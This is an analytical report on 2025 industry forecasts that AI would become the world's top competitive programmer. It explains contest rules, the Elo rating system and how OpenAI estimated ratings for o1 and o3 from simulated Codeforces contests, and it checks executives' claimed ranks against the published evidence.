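# Industry forecasts of AI becoming the top competitive programmer and how they fared

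## How programming contests work and what first place could mean

In competitive programming, people write programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and a computer judges the programs on tests that the contestants cannot see. The first contests date from the 1970s, and hundreds of thousands of people now take part, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). AI researchers have long used contest problems to measure how well their systems reason. In early 2025, leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said that an AI model could become the best competitive programmer in the world by the end of that year. Contests differ in who may enter, how they are scored and what kinds of problems they set, so an AI system can come first in one sense but not in another.

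### One problem from statement to verdict

A typical contest problem is Backspace, which Li and colleagues reproduce from the contest website Codeforces. The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter, but may press Backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter on the screen or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if some choice of Backspaces leaves exactly t, and NO otherwise. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" if Backspace replaces the first and fourth letters, but it cannot become "bb".

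The limits make the problem difficult. A string can have 100,000 letters, one input can hold 200,000 letters in all, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. The obvious method is to try every way of choosing which letters to replace. Each extra letter doubles the number of ways, so 50 letters give about a thousand trillion, far too many for a modern computer that performs some hundreds of millions of simple operations a second.

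A much faster method starts at the ends of both strings and works backwards. If the last letters match, the program crosses off both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which also deletes a letter before it, so the program crosses two letters off s. If t runs out, the answer is YES, because the typist can press Backspace for whatever remains of s. If s runs out first, the answer is NO. For "ababa" and "bb", the program crosses off "ba", then "ba" again, then the last "a", without matching any letter of t, so the answer is NO. The program checks each letter at most once, so it can process 200,000 letters in a fraction of a second.

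The contestant now writes this out as code, tries it on the examples in the statement and submits it. One plausible mistake is to check only whether the letters of t occur in s in the right order. That program prints YES for "ababa" and "bb", so it fails the published example. The hidden tests cover cases that the examples miss, such as a rare combination of letters or a string of the maximum length. The judging computer runs the program on each test in turn and returns a verdict. The common failures on Codeforces are "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" (which even a correct method would get if it took three seconds), "memory limit exceeded" and "runtime error" (the program crashed).

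Backspace is a medium-difficulty problem, rated 1500 on a scale from 800 to 3500. An expert may take hours to find the idea needed to solve a problem at the top of that scale.

### The main contests

Codeforces holds frequent online rounds. Under the default rules posted by its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, a round lasts two hours and has five problems. During the round, the judge runs only a few "pretests", usually two to ten according to Codeforces. The full set of tests runs afterwards, so a solution that passes the pretests can still fail. A problem loses 1/250 of its starting value every minute, and each earlier attempt that got past the first test deducts another 50 points, though a solved problem always keeps at least 30 percent of its starting value. Someone who solves a 1,500-point problem after 40 minutes, with one such failed attempt, gets 1,210 points. Contestants can earn another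 100 points by finding a test that breaks a rival's program.

Each rated round also changes the contestants' ratings. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (Mirzayanov, 2015) describes the method as an extension of Elo, the chess rating system, to contests with many players. A contestant rated 200 points above another has about a 75 percent chance of finishing ahead, and a 400-point gap raises that to about 90 percent. The system uses everyone's ratings to calculate each contestant's expected place. A contestant's rating generally rises if they finish above that place and falls if they finish below it.

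Ratings vary widely even among the top ten competitors. An undated ranking beside the Codeforces thread *Can someone explain how hacking in codefores work* lists the leader, who competes as "tourist", with a rating of 4009 and the tenth-placed user with 3386. Under the Elo formula, the leader would finish ahead of the tenth-placed user about 97 times in 100, so a system can be among the ten best in the world and still be far from first.

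In September 2024 Mirzayanov barred the use of AI systems to solve problems in rated rounds, even for people who take part out of competition. An AI system therefore has no legitimate way to earn a public rating. Any rating a company quotes for its model is an estimate, usually from simulated contests. The company privately gives the model the problems from a past contest and ranks its score among the human results.

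The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest for school students, who compete as individuals. Under the 2026 rules, they get three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day. Each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600, and is divided into subtasks with their own limits. If Backspace had been an IOI task, one subtask might have limited the strings to 15 letters, and the try-everything method would have earned the points for that subtask. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per task and keep their best result on each subtask. If one submission gets 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another gets 0 and 40, the score is 70. Contestants get no extra points for speed and lose none for failed submissions, though each one counts toward the 50. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues,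 2026) explains that about one contestant in twelve receives a gold medal. A gold-medal score can therefore be well below the winner's.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students. In its World Finals, teams of three compete for five hours, and each team shares one computer. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, with no partial credit, and lower total time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the minute at which the team solved it, plus 20 penalty minutes for every earlier rejected attempt, so a problem solved at minute 50 on the third try adds 90 minutes. Rejected attempts at a problem the team never solves add nothing. First place goes to a team, and nobody who has already competed in two World Finals may enter, which excludes some of the most experienced contestants.

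AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs the closest thing to an open world championship for individuals, the World Tour Finals. For the 2026 finals, it invited 12 people to Tokyo for an Algorithm division and 12 for a Heuristic division, based on their results in the previous year's contests. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points. Total points decide the ranking, so a finalist who solves only one 2,500-point problem beats one who solves only the two 900-point problems, however quickly. Time breaks ties, with five minutes added per wrong attempt.

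Codeforces rounds, the IOI, the ICPC and AtCoder's Algorithm division are mainly algorithm contests. Their problems have exact solutions, which a program either finds within the limits or does not. A heuristic contest sets a single optimisation problem that no one can expect to solve perfectly, and ranks people by how good their answers are. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems that AtCoder staff helped to write, gives a typical example. The input is a large collection of deliveries on a grid, each with a pick-up and a drop-off point. The program must choose a set number of them and plan a round trip from the depot that visits each pick-up before its drop-off. Shorter routes score better, and the program has two seconds of computing time per input.

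Nobody can compute the best possible route in that time. Contestants instead use standard techniques such as simulated annealing, in which the program makes random changes to a route, keeps the improvements and, early on, also accepts some changes for the worse. They spend most of their effort choosing which changes to try, making each one quick to evaluate and tuning the rest by experiment. AtCoder's regular heuristic contests last either about four hours or one to two weeks, and contestants in the long ones keep improving their programs throughout. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* spreads one problem over two days and lets finalists resubmit every five minutes. The ranking shown during the contest is provisional. The final ranking is based on new inputs, so programs tuned too closely to the first set do worse.

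The heuristic contests also have a separate rating. According to atcoder_official, the site's account on Codeforces, this rating never falls and favours a contestant's best performances over the average. That suits the aim of encouraging people to take risks, but Imajuku and colleagues advise against using the rating for AI systems because one exceptional result can inflate it. They recommend averaging performance over many contests instead.

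AtCoder has closed most of its ordinary contests to AI as well. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* extended an AI ban to the Grand Contests, the series that selects the Algorithm finalists, in October 2025. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* applied a similar ban to the short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026, and the site plans separate human-only and with-AI divisions for the long ones. An AI system can compete live against the best humans only in a specially arranged exhibition match, where it works on the finalists' problems at the same time as they do. AtCoder announced one against an OpenAI system for each division of the 2026 finals, with a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen for anyone who beat it and came first.

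### Reasoning models and automatic judges

The AI systems are mostly reasoning models. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines these as language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, and the steps in its successful attempts are made more likely. The method needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure, which a contest judge provides. Ficek and colleagues use 64 problems in each training step, with 16 attempts at each. A computer compiles and runs the 1,024 resulting programs, so no person has to read them. A program receives a reward of 1 if it gets full credit and 0 if it does not.

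Such a sparse reward has drawbacks. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing, because the method works by comparing attempts. And a single score at the end of a very long chain of thought doesn't show which step went wrong. Even so, few other kinds of intellectual work come with thousands of hard problems and a ready-made automatic grader.

The same property also helps after training. A model's harness, the software around it, can have the model write many candidate programs, then run them on tests and choose which to submit. The computation used for this and for the model's own thinking is called test-time compute. Contest rules, which were written for people, limit submissions but not how many candidates a company's computers can produce in private.

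### Four readings of "number one"

Taken literally, "the top competitive programmer" might mean whoever has the highest rating on Codeforces, whose public ranking people widely use to compare programmers. An AI system would then need a higher rating than the human leader on the date in question. Since the rules keep AI out of rated rounds, the evidence has to come from simulated contests, which can mislead. Old problems may have leaked into the training data. Li and colleagues found that unchanged copies of old solutions solved 4.1 percent of problems set aside at random, but none of the problems newer than all the training data. Tests can also be too weak to catch wrong programs. In earlier collections of contest problems, between 30 and 60 percent of the programs that passed the available tests were wrong. Simulated contests also need a rule for timing, because Codeforces points fall by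 the minute and a company can use hardware to speed up its system. Even a perfect rating estimate would cover only algorithm problems.

On a looser reading, an AI system only has to come first in at least one elite contest. Good evidence would be a score above the best human's on the same new problems, with the same limits on time and submissions. It could come from an exhibition match or from a parallel run, in which the system attempts a contest's problems under similar limits but outside the official ranking. The evidence would be stronger if the organisers supervised the attempt. The significance of a win depends on the competitors, since the top scorer at the IOI is the best of the world's school students and the ICPC champion is a team. Luck also matters, because a contestant rated 200 points below a rival still finishes ahead about one time in four, and a company that tries many contests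 can publicise its best result.

If competitive programming includes both algorithm and heuristic contests, first place could require more: beating the best individuals in both. The natural test would be to win both divisions of AtCoder's finals, live and on the same problems as the finalists, because each division brings together a dozen of the leading specialists. Even excellent ICPC results would be only indirect evidence, since the humans there compete in teams. It is less clear whether the same system would have to win both divisions or whether a company could prepare a different one for each.

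The most demanding reading is that, from some date on, the AI is better than every human. Establishing this would take a series of wins in contests with different problem setters, by margins too large to put down to luck. A later human win would be strong evidence against the claim, though perhaps not decisive if the losing system was weaker than the best one available at the time.

A forecast's deadline also matters. Codeforces holds rounds all year, so an estimated rating can appear at any time. The IOI, the ICPC World Finals and AtCoder's finals are normally yearly, so a forecast that AI will be first by the end of a given year can be tested about once at each.

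## What company leaders predicted in 2024 and 2025

The forecasts that AI would become the top competitive programmer came mainly from OpenAI, and they followed a very fast rise in the company's estimated ratings for its own models. In September 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model and not a reasoning model, had an estimated Codeforces rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of human competitors, according to the OpenAI announcement that sberens quoted on Codeforces. A version of o1, the company's first reasoning model, had an estimated rating of 1807 after extra training for contests, higher than 93 percent of competitors.

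### The o3 announcement

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in a livestream with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its head of research, Mark Chen. Chen gave o3's estimated rating as 2727. According to an automatic transcript, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Chen, who used to compete and still coached, then said that his own best rating on a comparable site was about 2500 and that o3 had also passed the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One colleague was still above 3,000, and the speakers joked that he had "a few more months" to enjoy it.

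The blogger thezvi, in *o3, Oh My*, attributed the joke to Altman and thought he meant it. If so, it is the closest thing to a precursor of the 2025 forecasts, though its deadline was vague and its target modest. A rating of 3,000 is far below that of the world's best, and nobody in the livestream predicted first place. Some people at OpenAI had expected slower progress, including the researcher Nat McAleese, who wrote that day that he had thought a model better than Pachocki was further away.

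### Altman in Tokyo

Altman made his forecast on 3 February 2025 at the University of Tokyo. He and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, took questions from the university's leaders and 36 students, according to the university's *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025). In clips from the event, Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model was about the millionth best competitive programmer in the world, a later model reached the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He thought that OpenAI's "internal benchmark" now stood at around 50 and added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

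The forecast has a clear deadline, 31 December 2025, but it is tentative. Altman said "maybe" and gave no probability. He was also talking about a position on OpenAI's own benchmark. The 175th place came from comparing o3's estimated rating with the Codeforces ranking, and "number one" most naturally means the top of that same scale. A model could get there in simulated contests without ever competing directly against the top-ranked human. Altman did not mention AtCoder, the IOI or any other event that the model would have to win.

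Some coverage left out the "maybe". 21CTO's *OpenAI's Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers*, a summary of the talk, describes the internal model as "expected to become number 1" by the end of the year. Altman made broader and more confident remarks at the same event. According to dev.ua's *Sam Altman told students that trying to beat AI is like trying...*, which relays a report by Business Insider, he told students that they would not be better programmers than AI, and that the contest on raw power was over, or perhaps would be that year. The University of Tokyo's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI's Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025) also reports the two executives saying that people would not outdo AI on specific skills. Those remarks have no clear deadline and no scale for checking them, so the prediction about number one is the one worth testing.

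### Friar and Weil in March

A month later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke as if the forecast had already come true. At a Goldman Sachs technology conference in London on 5 March 2025, her slides listed o3 as the 175th best competitive coder in the world. According to the Goldman Sachs transcript, she then said her product team had assured her that "O3 mini is already the number one competitive coder in the world".

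This is almost certainly a mistake. o3-mini was the smaller and cheaper version of o3. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded the ratings on OpenAI's chart from the December livestream as 2727 for o3 and 2073 for o3-mini at its highest setting. A gap of 654 points means o3 would finish ahead of o3-mini about 98 times in 100. The presenters also said that o3-mini was still a couple of hundred points short of Chen. Friar may have been thinking of a newer internal model, but Altman had ranked that one around 50th only a month before.

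Weil, OpenAI's product chief, still placed the event in the future. He spoke on *Overpowered*, a YouTube show hosted by the entrepreneur Varun Mayya and the comedian Tanmay Bhat, and the Indian press reported his remarks in mid-March. According to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*, Mayya asked when AI would write working code without people, given that Anthropic, a rival company, expected coding to be 99 percent automated by 2027. Weil thought it would happen sooner and cited the contest ranks as evidence.

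Business Today's *'Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as...'* quotes the forecast at length. Weil thought 2025 was the year in which, "at least by competitive coding benchmarks", AI would become better than humans at competitive coding "forever". He compared this with multiplication, where computers passed people 70 years ago, and with chess, where he put the date at 15 years ago. (IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 28 years before Weil spoke.)

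Weil's forecast has the same deadline as Altman's but claims more. "Forever" means that humans would not regain the lead, just as nobody expects a person to beat a computer at multiplication again. A human win in a fair match after 2025 would therefore count against Weil, while Altman's forecast only required AI to reach the top once. Weil narrowed his claim by limiting it to benchmarks, but a sentence later he said that AI would get better than humans "at programming forever", which includes the large, badly specified projects that professional programmers work on and that no contest sets.

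Friar and Weil both had a commercial interest in their forecasts. Friar was speaking at a bank's conference and used part of her time to explain, as her "investor pitch", why OpenAI needed far more computing power. In the same month, Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* that many researchers regarded company leaders' talk of AI overtaking human intelligence as marketing. Outsiders can check a forecast about contest rank more easily than a claim about general intelligence.

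### Where the speakers disagree

The three executives described the same few models, but the ranks they quoted do not match. The table lists those ranks beside the ratings from OpenAI's December chart.

| Model | Estimated rating | Altman, 3 February | Friar, 5 March | Weil, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1258 | about 1,000,000th | – | about 1,000,000th |
| o1 | 1891 | top 10,000 | – | top 1,000 |
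| o3-mini (high) | 2073 | – | 1st | – |
| o3 | 2727 | 175th | 175th | 175th |
| Later internal model | – | around 50th | – | "already better" than o3 |

Altman did not name o1 in the clips, but 21CTO's summary says he ranked it 9,800th. Weil ranked it about 1,000th, although he had been on stage with Altman in Tokyo. OpenAI's ratings support Altman's figure. About 168,000 people had competed on Codeforces in the six months before o3's announcement. The contest-tuned model, rated 1807, did better than 93 percent of competitors, which would place it at about 11,800th among 168,000. o1's rating of 1891 should rank a little higher than that, close to Altman's figure and far from Weil's.

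A list of 168,000 people has no millionth place, so that figure must come from a larger group. The group may be the world's 30 to 40 million programmers, since Weil compared the millionth place with that number to put o1-preview in the "top 2-3%". But most of those programmers never enter contests. Their average skill at contest problems is unknown, and a rank among them isn't directly comparable to a rank among active Codeforces users. The climb from a millionth to 175th therefore looks steeper than it was, because the two ranks seem to come from different lists.

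### Other companies

Leaders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI do not seem to have made a comparable dated forecast about programming contests. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, came closest to implying one. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported in April 2024 that Musk expected AI to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. Taken literally, that would include the ability to win contests, but Musk did not mention them, and a system could rank first on Codeforces and still fall short of his forecast in many other ways.

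In October 2025, Musk challenged Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, to a coding contest against xAI's coming model, Grok 5, "a la Kasparov vs Deep Blue". He was responding to an interview in which Karpathy had said that AI with general human-level ability was about a decade away. Karpathy declined, saying that he would rather work with the model than against it and that his own contribution in such a match would shrink to almost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Musk challenges legendary AI researcher Karpathy to an AI coding showdown* pointed out that Grok had yet to post a score on contest problems. The challenge was not much of a forecast, because Musk gave no date and Karpathy is known for his research and teaching, so beating him would not have made Grok the best competitive programmer.

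In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later doubted that this had come true on time. The well-known forecast concerns ordinary software work and has no bearing on who wins programming contests.

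### From 175th to first

Altman did not explain why he expected a rise from 50th place to first. One can extrapolate from the ranks he listed, but the answer depends heavily on the scale used.

OpenAI announced o3, at 175th, on 20 December 2024. Altman gave the figure of 50th on 3 February 2025, which was 45 days later. In that time the rank had fallen by a factor of 175/50, or 3.5. Another 45 days at the same pace would take the model from 50th to about 14th. It would reach 4th after 90 days and come very close to 1st after 135. More exactly, the number of 45-day periods needed is

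ln 50 / ln 3.5 ≈ 3.1

which is about 140 days, so the model would reach first place in late June 2025. OpenAI may well have tested o3 some time before announcing it. If the true interval was two months, the same calculation gives a little over six months from the talk, or early August. Altman's "around 50" is also loose. With the 45-day interval, a true rank of 40th would bring the date forward to late May, and 60th would push it back to late July. All of these dates fall well before the end of the year.

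A projection based on places instead would be unrealistic. The model gained 125 places in 45 days and had 49 left to gain, so at that rate it would have been first by 21 February.

But gaining a place takes more improvement near the top of the ranking. Many contestants have middling ratings, so a small improvement there overtakes thousands of them, while the few contestants at the top are far apart. Going by the Codeforces ratings given earlier for tenth place (3386) and the leader (4009), o3 would have needed about 660 more points to climb from 175th to 10th, and about another 620 to climb from 10th to first.

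Ratings are a better scale than ranks because a given gap always means the same chance of finishing ahead. Altman gave no rating for the internal model, but the ratings of 10th and 175th place suggest one. If rating falls by an equal amount each time the rank number doubles, 50th place would be rated roughly 3,000, about the same as the colleague in the December joke. That would be about 290 points above o3 and about 1,000 below the leader. A contestant rated 3,000 would finish ahead of the leader only about once in 300 contests.

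The projected date hardly changes, however. At 290 points every 45 days, the remaining 1,000 points would take about five months, until early July. The extrapolation by factors had already mostly accounted for there being fewer competitors near the top, because it treated moving from 50th to 14th as equal in difficulty to moving from 14th to 4th.

Whether the pace would hold matters much more, and it seems to have been falling already, judging by OpenAI's own numbers. Between the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the announcement of o3 99 days later, the estimated rating rose from 1258 to 2727. That is about 670 points per 45 days, more than twice the later pace. If each 45-day gain after the Tokyo talk had been half the one before, the model would have levelled off near 3,300 and never reached even the top ten. Altman's deadline left some slack, because gaining 1,000 points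 in the 331 days from 3 February to 31 December required only about 135 points per 45 days, a little under half the recent pace. His "maybe" was fair, since the forecast could just about come true if the pace halved once more, but not if it kept halving.

Researchers at OpenAI argued in December that models would keep improving at the same pace. Jason Wei pointed out that o3 came only three months after o1, whereas the older approach of training larger models on more text had produced a new model every one to two years. His colleague Noam Brown saw "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue".

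thezvi thought that three months was too flattering. OpenAI had put o1-preview through safety testing before it released the model, but it announced o3 before that testing had properly begun. He put the real interval at four to five months. Stretching the earlier rise over four and a half months brings it down to about 490 points per 45 days, which makes the later slowdown milder without removing it.

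His second objection was that much of the improvement from o1 to o3 came from letting the model use more computation on each task, in some cases over $1,000 worth. Chen had said that o3 achieved its contest result at its "most aggressive" setting for test-time compute. A company can raise spending on computation tenfold once or twice before it becomes too expensive, and later gains then have to come from better training or more efficient models. thezvi also expected the easiest improvements to come first, because training models to reason in this way was still new. But he allowed that o3 might offset all this by speeding up the research that led to its successor.

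## Simulated contests and the claimed ranks of 175th and 50th

The quoted ranks for OpenAI's models come from simulated participation in contests that the models never entered. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, the month of Altman's talk in Tokyo, explains how the company estimated the ratings. The paper covers an early version of o3 and several older models, and its appendix lists o3's result on every problem.

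### How a model gets a rating

To test o3 on problems it could not have seen in training, OpenAI chose 12 Codeforces contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024, after the cut-off date of o3's training data. The contests had 102 problems in all and were open to Division 1, the site's stronger group of contestants. The researchers also searched for signs that o3 had seen the problems and found none. They left out one contest because it had an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was inconvenient to grade.

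The model then wrote programs for each problem. Judging by the column headings in the appendix, o3 wrote 1,162 per problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them by estimated quality. OpenAI allowed up to ten submissions per problem and ran them against the full set of tests. If any of them passed, the problem counted as solved, and the programs rejected before it counted as failed attempts.

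On Codeforces a solution also loses points with time, so OpenAI based the model's scores on human times. For each problem the model solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem in the real contest with the same number of failed attempts. Suppose a problem starts at 1,500 points and loses 6 points a minute, and the people who solved it without a failed attempt took a median of 40 minutes. The model would get 1,260 points for solving it at the first attempt, even if it had the program ready after five minutes, which would have earned a person 1,470.

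These scores add up to a total for each contest, which determines a place among the human contestants. In the last of the 12 contests, Codeforces Round 969, o3 solved the three easiest of the six problems and scored 2,757 points.

To turn the places into a rating, OpenAI used the Elo formula. If contestants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

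If A and B have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and A's chance is 1/2. If B is rated 1,000 points higher, the exponent is 2.5. Since 10^2.5 is about 316, A's chance is about 1/317, or 0.3 percent.

OpenAI knew the human ratings and the model's places, so it looked for the model rating that made those places most likely. Suppose a model enters a contest with 100 people, all rated 2400, and finishes ahead of 80 of them. The best fit is the rating at which it has an 80 percent chance of beating each one. That requires a gap of 400 × log10(0.8/0.2), or about 241 points, which puts the model at about 2641. Had it finished ahead of 90 people, its rating would have been about 2782. Opponents' ratings differ in a real contest, but the best fit is still the rating at which the number of people the model is expected to beat equals the number it did beat.

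OpenAI averaged over the contests so that those with the most participants would not dominate. It also tried the method on people, and it recovered their known ratings. A simpler method, which predicts a rating from the share of problems solved, gave similar values. These checks make an error in the arithmetic unlikely, but they can't show whether the model and the humans worked under comparable conditions.

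### From 808 to 2724

The paper's ratings rise steeply from one model to the next. OpenAI built o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for contests, for the 2024 informatics olympiad.

| Model | Estimated rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the published examples | 2092 | 96th |
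| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The three o1-ioi rows describe the same model and differ only in how submissions were chosen. Trying each program on the examples in the problem statement, as any human contestant would, added 285 points. The full strategy added another 122 points. It had the model write extra test inputs, grouped programs that gave identical outputs, and used a learned scoring function to help choose among the groups. By the Elo formula, the combined gain of 407 points means that o1-ioi with the full strategy would finish ahead of o1-ioi with neither step about 91 percent of the time.

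OpenAI presented o3 as proof that such hand-built strategies were no longer necessary, because reinforcement learning had led the model to check its own work. When a correct answer was hard to recognise, o3 often wrote a slow but simple second program, ran it and its main solution on small inputs, and compared the results. For the Backspace problem, the slow program could try every way of pressing the key on very short strings.

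Nonetheless, o3's rating depended partly on how its submissions were selected. For each problem, the appendix gives the share of the 1,162 programs that were correct, so one can calculate how o3 would have done without the scoring function. A single program picked at random would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems on average, and ten random picks would have solved about 62. With the scoring function choosing the ten, o3 solved 73. Its first submission was correct for 62 of those, about the same number as with ten random picks.

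The paper's figures don't fully agree with those OpenAI gave elsewhere. It lists o3's rating as 2724, nearly the same as the 2727 in the December livestream, but lists o1's as 1673, compared with 1891 in the December chart. The two o1 figures may describe different versions or settings, but a 218-point gap under one model name is a reason not to read too much into small differences.

### Easy problems missed, hard ones solved

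Codeforces sets the rating of a problem so that a contestant with the same rating has about an even chance of solving it. A human contestant rated 2724 should therefore solve about 98 percent of problems rated 2000 and about 2 percent of those rated 3400.

o3's results were much less regular. In contest 1943, Codeforces Round 934, it solved a problem rated 2800 and failed one rated 2000. Only one of its 1,162 programs for the easier problem was correct, and the scoring function did not pick it. For the harder problem 14 were correct, and the scoring function put one of them first. Ten random picks would have included a correct program only 11 percent of the time, so the surprising success in this contest depended heavily on good selection.

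In the same contest, o3 also wrote correct programs 73 percent of the time for a problem rated 2400, but only 10 percent of the time for the opening problem, rated 1300. Elsewhere it solved problems rated 3300 and 3400, which most people with its overall rating would have had little chance of solving.

Those two were exceptions, though. Of the 24 problems rated 3000 or higher, o3 solved three. The strongest contestants usually solve the easy and medium problems quickly, so the harder ones separate them from one another. A model could become more reliable on everything below 3000 and still have little chance of finishing first.

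OpenAI also compared o3 with people who had entered at least eight of the 12 contests. The best of them solved more than 85 percent of the problems in the contests they entered, while o3 solved 73 of 102, or about 72 percent. In the paper's appendix, OpenAI describes the very best humans as "much stronger than o3", but in the conclusion it writes that more computation for training and for answering lets the models "nearly match the best humans in the world". Being among the top 200 on a site with well over 100,000 active contestants could justify "nearly", but o3's rating does not, because it is nearly 1,300 points below the leader's 4009. With that gap, o3 would finish ahead of the leader about once in 1,600 contests.

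### Did the simulation favour the model?

o3 was allowed ten submissions per problem, and people on Codeforces can also resubmit after a failure, with a penalty. o3 needed more than one submission for only 11 of the 73 problems it solved, and more than four for only one, which it solved after eight failures. Its larger advantage came from writing 1,162 complete programs for each problem and submitting only the most promising ones, which no human can do during a contest.

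Judging o3's programs on the full tests also helped it. A contestant whose program passes the pretests but later fails the full tests can no longer fix it, whereas o3 got the full verdict immediately and could submit another program. OpenAI didn't know which tests had been pretests, but argued that Division 1 pretests usually catch nearly all errors. Based on the appendix, this advantage could have affected at most 11 solved problems, because o3 solved the others on its first submission and those programs would also have passed under the real rules.

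However, o3's ten submissions were independent of one another. When one failed, o3 moved on to the next program on its list, whereas a person who sees "time limit exceeded" knows that the method may be right but too slow and can speed it up.

Using human median times also lowered the rating. A model can work on every problem from the first minute, and with enough processors it can write all its candidate programs in parallel. OpenAI calculated that o3's real thinking time, on a very large cluster, would have given it a higher rating, but didn't publish the figure. The company chose the median because it regarded the speed advantage as inherent to the model and wanted to reduce it. That is reasonable for measuring problem-solving ability, but speed also helps win contests, so the published rating may be too low for predicting who would win one.

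Some of these effects raise the rating and others lower it, and nobody has published an estimate of their combined effect. The rating also has statistical error, for which OpenAI gave no margin. Results from single contests vary a great deal. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on two small reasoning models from the chipmaker Nvidia, lists results for 51 Codeforces rounds. The larger model performed at a rating above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing even with eight attempts per problem.

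Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested how far the details of a simulation can shift the result. They ran five models on Codeforces contests from 2025 and changed one detail at a time:

- **Order of submissions.** When a model submitted all its failed programs before the correct one, its rating in a single contest fell by as much as 394 points compared with submitting the correct one first.
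- **Choice of contests.** DeepSeek v3.1 performed at 2070 in Division 2 contests and at 948 in Division 4, which is meant for beginners.
- **Luck.** One model's average over the same eight contests differed by 349 points between runs. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, and its rating changed by 1,348 points.

They also point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose rating was first reported as 2,029 and later, for the same version, as 1,530.

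These are mostly worst cases. The order of submissions changed DeepSeek v3.1's rating by 70 points or less on average. When a model solves one problem or none, its rating depends heavily on that single problem, whereas o3 solved about six per contest. OpenAI also used only contests open to Division 1, which avoids the largest effect. Still, if o3's single-contest ratings had a standard deviation of 350 points, an assumed but not extreme figure, the average over 12 contests would have a standard error of about 100.

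### What "175th" means

OpenAI's paper places o3 "among the top 200 active participants worldwide", based on its rating and its share of solved problems, but does not give the rank of 175th. That number was already circulating in December 2024, when thezvi quoted a commentator called Deedy, who equated the announced rating of 2727 with 175th place. Altman and his colleagues then used the number as if it were a result.

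A small error in o3's rating of 2727 would change its rank on the Codeforces list a lot, because many people have similar ratings. Judging by the ratings of 175th and 10th place, the rank roughly halves with every 160 points gained, so a rating 100 points higher or lower would put o3 at about 115th or 270th.

The evidence supports "top 200" but not a rank as exact as "175th". The claim is still much better supported than most company statements about AI. Outsiders know which contests OpenAI used, which problems o3 solved and how OpenAI calculated the rating from the points. They can't rerun the early version of o3 it tested, but they can check that the listed results are consistent with the rating. None of the possible errors is large enough to change the main finding that o3 was an excellent competitor but far from first.

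### The missing evidence for "50th"

OpenAI does not seem to have published comparable evidence for the internal model that Altman ranked around 50th. 42neurons repeated the rank as Altman's claim in *OpenAI models' Codeforces elo ratings over time*, and 21CTO also reported it, but neither gave a rating, a list of contests or a method. OpenAI's paper, published the same month, covers models only up to o3.

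Altman may well have been right, since OpenAI had a working procedure for testing models and would naturally have run it on each new one. But reusing the same 12 contests would have risked leakage. All of them had ended by the end of August 2024, and the paper mentions that even a later version of o3 had newer training data than the version that earned the Codeforces rating. A model from early 2025 could have had solutions to some of these contests in its training data. OpenAI may have switched to newer contests to avoid this, but it hasn't said so.

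The forecast also started from the rank of 50th. If the internal model was really 100th, it had further to climb by the end of the year and had improved more slowly since o3 than Altman implied. The 50th place deserves much less weight than the 175th, which is a documented estimate with a wide margin, because it rests on an executive's recollection of an unpublished test.

OpenAI's next public release came in April 2025, when it announced the finished o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. The announcement described o3 as setting a new record on Codeforces (OpenAI, 2025). According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI*, the ratings were 2706 for o3 and 2719 for o4-mini. Both are slightly below December's 2727 and about 300 points short of what 50th place would probably require. The announcement's notes explain how OpenAI ran several other tests, but not how it calculated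 these ratings. The April ratings don't contradict Altman, because the internal model might have been a different system that was not ready for release. However, the public still had no model at that level ten weeks after his talk.

### Ratings for later models

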